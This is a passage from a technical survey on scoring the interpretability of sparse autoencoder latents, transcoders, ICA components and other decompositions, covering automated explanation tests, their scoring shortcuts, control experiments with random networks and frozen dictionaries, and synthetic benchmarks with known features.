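Evaluators can score a component only if it fires often enough to supply passages, and the share of components that meet this requirement differs between methods. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran SAEs for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. About 30 per cent of latents fired fewer than 200 times in an SAE with 131,000 latents, compared with about 10 per cent in one with 16,000. The average ICA side in the earlier example, with a density of 1.3 per cent, would fire 130,000 times in the same text. A minimum of 200 firings would therefore exclude nearly a third of the wide SAE's latents and almost none of the ICA components.

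Excluding some latents from scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 70 per cent of an SAE's latents that remain score 0.80 and the excluded ones would have scored 0.60. The full dictionary averages 0.74, but the study reports 0.80. If ICA keeps all its components and scores 0.76, the study ranks it below the SAE even though it beats the full dictionary. Evaluators can still put bounds on the full average without scores for the excluded latents. If those latents average between 0.5, which is chance, and 1, the full dictionary averages between 0.71 and 0.86.

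Searching more text recovers some of the missing components, and the choice of text matters too. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share of latents with fewer than 200 firings fell from 30 to 15 per cent. The minimum number of firings also depends on the test. An intruder test that takes four passages from each tenth of a component's activity range needs at least 40 passages in which the component fires. Every score should therefore be reported with the share of components that qualified for it.

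### Choosing the passages

All methods should use the same corpus, passage length, rule for cutting passages and start-of-text marker. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the activity values of SAE latents in GPT-2 Small on stored passages. The new values had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones when passages began with the usual start-of-text marker. The correlation was 0.082 without the marker, because the first word's vector became about 29 times as long as a typical one and accounted for most of the SAE's activity.

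Evaluators then choose which firings to show the explainer. If they show only the strongest, the surname latent's passages might all contain "kowski", and the explainer might describe that string and miss the other surnames. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports this problem for SAEs trained on the expert sublayers of language models, so it shows the explainer the five strongest passages and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest passages were more concise and specific but missed weaker firings. Random sampling covered more of the range of firing strengths but sometimes covered the strongest firings less well. Sampling from each tenth of the range could produce descriptions too broad to mean much.

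Whatever the rule for choosing examples, the judge has to use passages that the explainer was not given. Chen found that the current version of delphi, a widely used open-source pipeline, drew the explainer's passages and the test passages with the same random seed, so the explainer was given 10 of the 50 test passages for every latent. This overlap would reward descriptions that list particular words from those passages.

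Evaluators should choose the passages where a component doesn't fire as carefully as those where it does. Suppose a component fires on Polish surnames. Few random passages contain any surname, so the description "surnames" would score about as well as "Polish surnames". Adding passages with English and Italian surnames would show that "surnames" is too broad. Evaluators should use the same procedure to find these harder passages for each method, for example by taking the non-firing passages most similar to the firing ones.

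The share of firing examples in the test set also affects the judge's accuracy. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows the judge 10 of a component's strongest firings and 15 random tokens, so a judge that rejected all 25 would be 60 per cent accurate. A purely random test set may contain no firings. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. If firings are independent, 20 random passages of 32 tokens contain none of them 94 per cent of the time. In those cases, a judge that rejected every passage would be perfectly accurate, regardless of the description.

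### What the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and show it 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the tokens where the feature fires and lists their activity values after each passage. A comparison should use the same explainer, the same number and length of passages, and the same limit on description length for every method.

Raw activity values are on different scales across methods, so they need adapting. Dividing by each component's maximum gives them a common scale, but causal importances are often near 1, so many of a subcomponent's firings would look equally strong. Ranking each firing among the component's own firings avoids this, except where values are tied. If a component's activity can be positive or negative, the explainer should see one sign at a time.

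The instructions may also need adapting, because some contain claims about how components work. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing neurons, tells its explainer that activity can depend only on words before the one where the neuron fires. This is true for neurons and per-layer transcoder latents in an ordinary language model, but not for causal importance, which also depends on later tokens. An explainer given this instruction would ignore part of the evidence about a subcomponent.

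Some pipelines give the explainer evidence other than passages. *SAE Interprets MoE* adds the ten next tokens that a latent's output vector most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. This works for components that write directly to the residual stream, but a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix writes to the hidden neurons, so listing its tokens would require a further convention. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no passages. It inserts a latent's decoder vector into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe the vector. The method transfers between separately trained SAEs, but this doesn't show that it would describe ICA directions or subcomponents equally well. The main comparison should therefore give the explainer only passages, and explanations that use other evidence should be scored separately.

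### Five ways to score

**Simulation** is the most detailed test. The judge reads the description and predicts an activity value $\hat a_t$ for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation with the recorded values $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2\;\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Doubling all of a component's values leaves $r$ unchanged, so simulation doesn't require components to share a scale. But nonlinear changes can alter $r$. If predictions of 0, 1 and 2 match a component's values exactly, squaring the values to 0, 1 and 4 lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.96. A subcomponent's score can therefore depend on whether evaluators use its activation or its causal importance.

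**Detection** replaces these predictions with a yes or no for each passage. The judge accepts a passage if the description implies that the component fires somewhere in it. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of passage:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of firing passages accepted} + \text{share of non-firing passages rejected}\right)$$

If the judge accepts 8 of 10 firing passages and rejects 9 of 10 others, the score is 0.85.

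**Fuzzing** uses the same formula, but the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. In firing passages, the marks are on the tokens where the component fires, and in the other passages they are on tokens where it doesn't. A description that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. The opposite pattern suggests that the explainer recognised the context but missed the tokens.

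**Purity** is the share of a component's firing passages that fit the description. If 70 of 100 firing passages contain a Polish surname, the purity of "Polish surnames" is 0.7. A broad description can inflate purity because it fits most passages, whether or not the component fires. The description "text" has a purity of 1, but its chance level, the share of random passages that fit, is also 1. With the same judge and question, purity equals the first half of the detection score. It adds information only when evaluators use activity strength, for example by ranking all passages by activity value and measuring how concentrated the fitting passages are near the top.

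**The intruder test** needs no description. If the judge finds $c_d$ of $n_d$ intruders when the other passages come from the *d*-th tenth of the activity range, the score is

$$S_{\text{intruder}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{c_d}{n_d}$$

| Score | Chance level | Activity information needed | Methods it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | A value at every token | All, one sign at a time, including components that almost always fire, if their values vary |
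| Detection | 0.5 | Whether the component fires in each passage | All, given a threshold and enough non-firing passages |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | Which tokens the component fires on | All, given a threshold and enough non-firing passages |
| Purity | The share of random passages that fit | Which passages have firings, or their ranks | All, given a threshold |
| Intruder test | 0.2 | Firing tokens and their tenth of the range | All, given non-firing passages and enough firings in each tenth |

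Comparing raw scores across the two tests is misleading because their chance levels differ. An intruder score of 0.6 and a detection score of 0.75 are both halfway between chance and a perfect score. The tests may still differ in difficulty, so a study should use the same test for every method it compares.

Paulo and colleagues also describe two alternatives that need no answers from a judge. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure the similarity between a description and each passage. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text of a firing passage. Both have a chance level of 0.5. Surprisal scores correlated most weakly with the other scores.

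### Agreement with human judgements

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a language model's intruder scores match people's. They trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They then took the test themselves on 56 latents and found the intruder in 65 per cent of trials overall, and in 78 per cent when the other passages came from the highest tenths of the range. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

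They then compared these human scores with automated scores for the same latents.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The intruder test has an advantage here because the people and the model did the same task. People who read descriptions and took the detection test might have agreed more closely with automated detection. Still, a correlation of 0.84 is high given how few trials each person did. With 15 trials and a true success rate of 65 per cent, a latent's human score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The correlation between two people's scores was 0.87 on 40 latents with three to five trials each.

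Claude usually scored latents lower than the people did, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too obscure for a human reader. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, found the intruder in only 27 per cent of trials, so most latents would look nearly uninterpretable with it as the judge.

This supports ranking the latents of one SAE with a capable judge. Comparing methods also requires the judge to underrate every kind of component by about the same amount. If people score 10 points above the judge on SAE latents and 20 points above it on subcomponents, the automated comparison is biased by 10 points against parameter decomposition. To check for such a bias, people would have to take the test on a sample of components from each method, ideally without knowing which method each component came from.

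Example embedding, in the last row of the table, is a description-free score that takes less compute. It uses a model with 22 million parameters to measure whether a new firing passage is more similar to other firing passages than to non-firing ones. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the score gives too little weight to the firing token. If so, it would favour methods whose components follow topics over those whose components respond to particular words.

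### Points available without reading the description

Chen measured how much of a description's score someone could earn without reading the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random SAE latents in GPT-2 Small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores. Neuronpedia had cut each firing passage to 17 tokens around the strongest firing, so the strongest firing was on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. Accepting every passage with a mark on its ninth token gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

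A rule that uses only the number of marks does almost as well, scoring 0.969, because non-firing passages carried 3.6 marks on average and firing passages 1.9. The ninth-token result is less certain because, unlike the count, it depends on where the marks fell in non-firing passages. The site does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from code whose exact version is unknown. If the marks in those passages fell at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the judges.

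The size of such a shortcut has a simple limit. Suppose 80 per cent of firing passages have one mark and the rest have two, while every non-firing passage has two. Accepting all passages with one mark gives (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. In general, the best score from the marks alone is

$$\text{BA}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

where *D* is the total variation distance between the mark patterns of the two groups. It is 0 when both groups have the same mix of patterns and 1 when they have no pattern in common.

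Simulation has a different shortcut, because evaluators often mix a component's strongest passages with random ones. Chen took 400 neurons from a public OpenAI dataset of 2023, in which GPT-4 had predicted the activity values. Predicting activity throughout the five strongest passages, which the dataset lists first, and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had not seen this order, so it could not have used it. But the result shows that a judge can score well by recognising the right passages without locating the right tokens. To separate the two skills, Chen splits the correlation into

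$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_w + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. $B$ and $\hat B$ are the shares of variance between passages in the recorded and predicted values, respectively. Reporting $r_w$ alongside $r$ shows how well the judge places activity on the right tokens.

It is less clear whether these shortcuts change any conclusions. Chen compared one judge's simulation scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions. The average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The order of the latents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had reordered them. The stored fuzzing runs also showed no sign that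 judges relied on the ninth token, but only 16 passages per judge could have revealed such reliance.

This reassurance applies only to rankings within one SAE. A comparison of methods depends on the level of their scores, and the shortcuts may help some methods more than others. In the Neuronpedia runs, firing passages had marks only on tokens with at least 30 per cent of the passage's highest activity, while the number of marks in non-firing passages depended on all active tokens. If a latent fires on exactly one token per passage, every passage has one mark, so the number of marks doesn't distinguish firing passages from the others. If a neuron is active on six tokens, two of them strongly, firing passages have two marks and the others have six, so the number does distinguish them.

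The intruder test can have a similar weakness. Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in the intruder, matching only the number of highlights in the other passages. If a component fires on three adjacent tokens, three random tokens in a 32-token passage will be adjacent only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a judge could find the intruder from the layout of the highlights. Evaluators can check for this by replacing every word with a placeholder, keeping the highlights, and seeing whether the judge still finds the intruder more than 20 per cent of the time.

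Cutting passages at random positions removes the position shortcut. Copying the mark pattern of a random firing passage onto each non-firing passage should remove the mark shortcut, and the same fix would work for intruders. Chen derived this second correction but didn't test it. Until pipelines include such changes, each method's score should appear next to the best score possible without reading, measured on the same passages. Tests with shuffled descriptions, covered in a later section, complement this check.

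### When explainers disagree

One component can receive different descriptions from different explainers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected descriptions of 16,384 SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They measured agreement by splitting each description into phrases and grouping similar phrases. With *n* explainers, the agreement is

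$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{n - 1}\,w_k$$

where $E_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group *k*, and $w_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer's phrases have a combined weight of 1. If two of three explainers write "Polish surnames" and the third writes "sports reporting", the agreement is 0.33. If all three write "Polish surnames", it is 1.

Agreement among explainers is helpful evidence, but all three can make the same mistake. Some of the disagreement in this study may have arisen because the explainers saw different passages. A comparison of decomposition methods should give the same passages to at least two explainers and report the scores for each. If the ranking of the methods changes with the explainer, the study has not established which method's components are easier to describe.

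Kim and colleagues also asked three interpretability researchers to sort the latents into categories, including one for noisy latents, whose passages have no coherent pattern. In a reference set of 233 latents, a rule based on automated scores labelled 58 per cent of the noisy ones as well explained and only 10 per cent as noisy. The researchers correctly identified between 67 and 87 per cent, depending on the session.

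The scores may be more useful than this suggests, because the rule's default cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that Kim and colleagues give as chance for all three scores. A stricter cut-off might have rejected many more noisy latents. One of the study's authors produced the reference labels with help from a language model. The three researchers also disagreed with each other, mainly over how strict to be about calling a latent well explained rather than noisy. Their combined judgements matched the reference labels better than any one researcher's did.

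### What a high score can hide

A description can score well and still leave out how strongly a component fires. Suppose the surname latent has a value of 20 on "kowski" and 2 on other Slavic surnames. The description "Slavic surnames" could get a perfect detection score, but it wouldn't help predict which firings are strong. Zhang and Wang criticise yes-or-no scoring for this reason. A simple additional test is to show the judge one strong and one weak firing and ask it to use the description to pick the stronger one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

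The strength of a firing does seem to carry information. In a variant of the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose took all five passages from firings of the same latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the range of firing strengths than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 per cent of the time when the four passages came from the highest tenth and the intruder from the lowest. With the roles reversed, it succeeded only about 13 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Perhaps the strongest firing looked like the clearest example of the pattern, so the judge picked one of the weaker passages.

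A description can also cover only one of a component's meanings. If the strongest firings of the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles all mention Socrates, the explainer's description may leave out the city. A test that uses only the strongest firings could then give the description "Socrates" a perfect score. If the firing passages were split equally between the two meanings, a perfect judge would accept half of them and reject all the non-firing ones, for a score of 0.75.

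*NeuronScope* divides a description into separate conditions, such as "mentions of Socrates" and "mentions of Los Angeles". This makes the description more accurate but complicates comparisons between methods. With enough conditions, a neuron that responds to ten unrelated things could score as well as a latent that responds to one. Evaluators can set the same limit on conditions for every method, or report how many conditions a component needs to reach a fixed score.

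### When users need descriptions

There is a stronger case for using the intruder test to compare methods, because differences between explainers can't affect it. The main objection is that users rarely work with raw passages. They rely on descriptions when they search 16,000 latents for those related to deception, or read a diagram of how a model reached an answer. The intruder test can't detect when a method's components are easy to recognise but hard to describe, which makes the method less useful for this work.

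Users also need a description to pick out one component among many, and ordinary description scores don't test this. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE latents that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents, spread over 18 sites. Users who already know the site would have fewer to choose from, between five and six on average, but the label still wouldn't tell them which to edit.

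McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure this. For a component *f* and a similar component *g*, the judge reads the description of *f* and two passages, one on which only *f* fires and one on which only *g* fires, then picks the passage more likely to activate *f*. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks correctly, and chance is 0.5. McCann has not tried the score with a language model as judge. The test would be harder for wide dictionaries, whose components tend to have closer neighbours. That is fair if users have to tell those neighbours apart, but it means the score depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the clarity of its components.

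Running the intruder test and a description score on the same components also helps to find the source of a gap in description scores. Suppose transcoder latents and subcomponents both score 0.70 on the intruder test, but the latents score 0.80 on detection and the subcomponents 0.65. The patterns are about equally visible in both, so the detection gap probably arises when the explainer describes them. The explainer's prompt may suit latents better, or the subcomponents' patterns may be harder to put into words. Evaluators could write descriptions by hand for 30 components of each kind and rerun the detection test. If the subcomponents' score rose to 0.80 and the latents' score stayed at 0.80, the explainer would have caused the gap.

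## Controls that show what a score means

An interpretability score is hard to understand on its own. Guessing scores 0.5 on a detection test, but a random direction may score higher because it happens to respond to a common word. To find out how much of a score is due to the decomposition, evaluators run controls, which repeat the same pipeline with one part removed or randomised.

### What each control rules out

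The simplest control uses random directions at the same site. The evaluator takes the dot product of each direction with the activations, sets a threshold that gives the same firing density as the method under test, and scores the random directions the same way as the fitted components. If the random directions score as well, the fitting added nothing that the test can detect.

In a partly frozen dictionary, one part of an SAE, such as its decoder, stays near its random starting values while the rest trains normally. A high score then shows that the test doesn't require the frozen part to learn anything.

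Evaluators can also randomise the network instead of the decomposition. They fit the method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same text. If the score stays high, the trained network's score is not evidence that the components reflect something the network learned.

Shuffling the descriptions keeps the components and passages fixed, but the judge receives each component's passages with a description of another component from the same method. Suppose the description "Polish surnames" scores 0.85 on detection, where chance is 0.50. On the same passages, a description from a random latent scores 0.55, and one from a closely related latent, "Russian surnames", scores 0.75. About 0.05 of the score above chance comes from the passages, perhaps from their format. Another 0.20 comes from the general topic, and the remaining 0.10 comes from what is specific to Polish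 surnames.

The intruder test has no descriptions to shuffle, but evaluators can take the four genuine passages from four different components of similar density, so that the passages no longer have a component in common. If the judge still finds the intruder in more than the 20 per cent of trials expected by chance, it is using some cue other than a shared meaning.

None of these controls shows which components are correct. To find out, evaluators need artificial data or a specially built network whose features they know in advance.

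### Building the controls for each method

Shuffled descriptions work for every method, because the procedure begins after the fitting. The other controls need some adaptation.

| Method | Random components | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | A random rotation of the MLP's hidden values | The random network's own neurons |
| PCA | Random orthogonal directions | Refit |
| ICA | A random rotation of the whitened activations | Refit |
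| Semi-NMF | Random directions, with coefficients computed as usual | Refit |
| SAE or transcoder | A frozen encoder or decoder | Retrain |
| Parameter decomposition | Random rank-one pieces that add up to the weights | Retrain with a different objective |

For parameter decomposition, an evaluator can't simply draw random pieces, because they have to add up to the original matrix. One solution is to draw a random set of perpendicular vectors $v_c$, each of length one, that spans the input space. Since $\sum_c v_c v_c^\top = I$,

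$$W = \sum_c (W v_c)\,v_c^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-one piece with $u_c = W v_c$, and the remainder Δ is zero. Averaging several such sums gives more pieces. The evaluator then trains only the network that predicts causal importance. Nearly all of the random pieces would probably be needed on most tokens, so few passages would have no firings and the intruder test might be impossible. The evaluator could avoid this by keeping only the largest subcomponent activations on each token, as long as the fitted subcomponents are scored the same way.

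A random network is harder to use. Parameter decomposition looks for the subcomponents that the model's predictions depend on, but an untrained model gives nearly the same probability to every token. Removing a subcomponent would hardly change these predictions, so the method could mark every subcomponent as unimportant. An evaluator could instead train the subcomponents to preserve each MLP's output, but would then have to redo the trained network's decomposition with that objective too. End-to-end transcoders need the same change.

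### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
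- the same randomised model with its trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, left in place.

Another version used trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no latent could learn to recognise a particular word.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents per SAE and was the judge in the fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while scores for the version with inconsistent embeddings stayed near the chance level of 0.5.

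In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also note that Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models in 2023. One possible reason is dictionary size. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have room for a latent per token. However, SAEs for Pythia-1B with just twice as many latents as dimensions had similar interpretability scores, so dictionary size is probably not the whole explanation.

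The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens their latents responded to. Let $q_i(v)$ be the share of latent *i*'s total activity, over its strongest passages, that falls on token *v*. The token entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_v q_i(v)\,\ln q_i(v)$$

A latent that fires only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its activity equally among four surname fragments has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

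Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, because a latent that fires at random also has high entropy. The latents with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy and interpretability scores near chance. Only the trained model had latents that were high on both measures. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The share of components that exceed a threshold on both measures would therefore distinguish the trained model from the random networks better than the average interpretability score does.

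### The same control in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on one layer of Pythia-1B using *SAEBench*, their suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the finished model and on the same model before training. The finished model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on detection but much higher on sparse probing.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as a profession or the language of a text. The evaluator finds the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on it. On the random network, this worked about as well as using single values from the residual stream, or worse. A latent that fires on the word "tasks" is easy to describe but rarely helps identify someone's profession.

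Part of the gap in probing comes from the networks rather than the SAEs. A classifier trained directly on the residual stream was 94 per cent accurate for the trained network and 84 per cent for the random one. The random network presumably does so well because its activations still depend on which words a text contains, and the procedure averages the activations over the whole text.

The detection test may have hidden some of the difference in interpretability. Each test set had ten random passages and four chosen because the latent fires in them. If the latent fires in none of the random passages, a judge that rejects every passage is right 71 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for the scores of two SAEs to differ. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their use of detection may partly explain why they found a gap where Heap and colleagues found almost none with fuzzing. But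 Heap and colleagues also got similar curves for trained and random models with detection, so the number of latents, the judge or the metric may matter more.

### Whether a high score on a random network discredits the metric

If an SAE gets the same score on an untrained network as on a trained one, that score can't show that the SAE has found features the network learned.

However, the latents of a random network can be interpretable in the ordinary sense. In one of Heap and colleagues' random models, the passages that most strongly activate a latent at layer 20 include "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". A reader can see that they share the word "Stark", although the explainer described the pattern as nouns for people or entities with authority.

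Heap and colleagues explain how such patterns could survive random weights. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse combination of features plus a little noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so a sparse method can still find properties of the text after a random layer. Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random MLP, SAEs could represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs at the same accuracy.

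The version with inconsistent embeddings kept the trained weights, but its score still fell to chance. This suggests that word identity accounts for much of the score. It is not conclusive, because the trained weights had never processed such inputs and may not have worked normally on them.

A high score for a random network therefore doesn't undermine the claim that people can tell when a component fires, but it does mean that the score alone can't establish that a component shows what the model has learned. The score can also mislead when comparing methods, because a method with more single-token components can score higher without explaining more of the model. In Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test, for example, the SAE had more single-token latents than the transcoder. Comparing methods within bands of token entropy would show how much this difference affects the scores.

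### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One control froze the decoder vectors at random values, and another froze the encoder vectors at random values. A third, with a soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder vector move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

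The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. All the SAEs use BatchTopK and have 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained. The editing test swaps latent values between two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo, to change one fact about Paris without changing others. Its score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving the others unchanged.

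| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On a detection test with GPT-4o mini, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

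The evidence is more mixed than the headline figures suggest. Those figures compare the trained SAE with the best control on each measure, so one control nearly matches it on probing and a different one matches it on editing. Across all models, layers and frozen variants, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

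The editing scores also need their own baseline. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at making the intended change and succeed completely at leaving everything else unchanged. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is close to that baseline. At layer 19 of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so that test could hardly have distinguished it from any control.

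The main difficulty with interpretability scores is that the judge is given only a latent's firing pattern, which depends on the encoder. Both decoder controls have fully trained encoders, so their high scores show that decoder directions have little effect on the judge's score, not that random components are interpretable. The frozen encoder is a more direct test of whether random components are interpretable, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. On this evidence, detection scores do separate learned firing patterns from random ones.

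The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it looks. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but 0.6 may be enough to represent the feature fairly well. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the probing score fell only to 0.637. They did not repeat the interpretability test at that limit.

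Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may represent a concept with several latents together, so that testing one latent misses what training adds. With five latents per probe, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best control 0.797. They treat this 6 per cent difference as marginal, but the control's margin over the chance level of 0.5 is 15 per cent smaller than the trained SAE's.

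The same controls would work for transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test. A transcoder with its encoder frozen at random weights would be the natural control for comparing interpretability, because its latents' firing patterns would be random.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions that fired at widely varying rates. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of which were among those that fired most often. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the directions used to build them.

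In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made a larger and more realistic data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that, for example, a feature for a dog breed could be active only when the feature for dogs is. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each decoder vector matched a true direction and how well each latent's firings matched those of a true feature. They measured the match between firings with the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's true occurrences that the latent finds.

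One of the SAEs used matching pursuit, a more expressive encoder that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_l \cdot r_t)\,d_l$$

Here $r_t$ is the remainder at step *t* and $d_l$ is the chosen latent's decoder vector, which has length one. An ordinary SAE computes all its activity values at once and can't adjust one choice based on another.

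Matching pursuit reconstructed the input best of all the SAEs but scored poorly on both measures of feature recovery. Suppose the input is a single feature that no latent matches. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it removes 36 per cent of the squared error. If another latent has a similarity of 0.5 to the remainder, the error falls to 48 per cent of its original value, so two latents that represent something else have explained about half of the feature.

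Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by changing the number of dimensions, which changes how much the features overlap. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed the data less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed it better, even though it recovered the true features less well.

Among the SAEs, a Matryoshka SAE recovered features best. It trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.88 despite relatively poor reconstruction. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained most of the information the SAE missed.

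The construction favours sparse dictionaries, since every activation vector is a sum of fixed directions with non-negative strengths. The ranking held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy, which suggests that the hierarchies don't favour the nested design. ICA could return at most 768 components, and the direction measure averages over matched pairs only, so ICA's score would cover 768 matches and the SAEs' scores 4,096. The data can't be used to test transcoders or parameter decomposition, because they contain no MLP and no weights.

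### A language model with known components

*Sparse Transformer* presents a five-layer language model, trained on children's stories, that can test those methods too. Its MLPs have 8,192 neurons each and keep only the eight most active on each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

The output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. These neurons scored 0.866 on a detection test, while the neurons of an ordinary model with about the same loss scored 0.605.

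A transcoder and an SAE were trained to produce the output of one of these MLPs. Both had 8,192 latents, with eight active on each token. Each neuron's score is the highest cosine similarity between its output vector and any latent's decoder vector. The average score was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also left 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.8 per cent for the SAE. The ranking stayed the same with four or 16 active latents and with two other forms of sparsity.

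In a random dictionary of 8,192 directions in the model's 256 dimensions, the direction closest to any given vector has a similarity to it of about 0.23 on average. The transcoder's raw score is only one and a half times the SAE's, but its gain over this random baseline is roughly twice as large.

The design gives the transcoder a large advantage because the MLP has almost exactly the same form, so a transcoder with the right weights could copy it perfectly. The SAE must identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors produced a given sum, which a one-step encoder may be unable to do even if its decoder is correct. MLPs in ordinary language models have many more active neurons, so a transcoder can only approximate them. If neurons were entered as a method, they would score 1 by definition.

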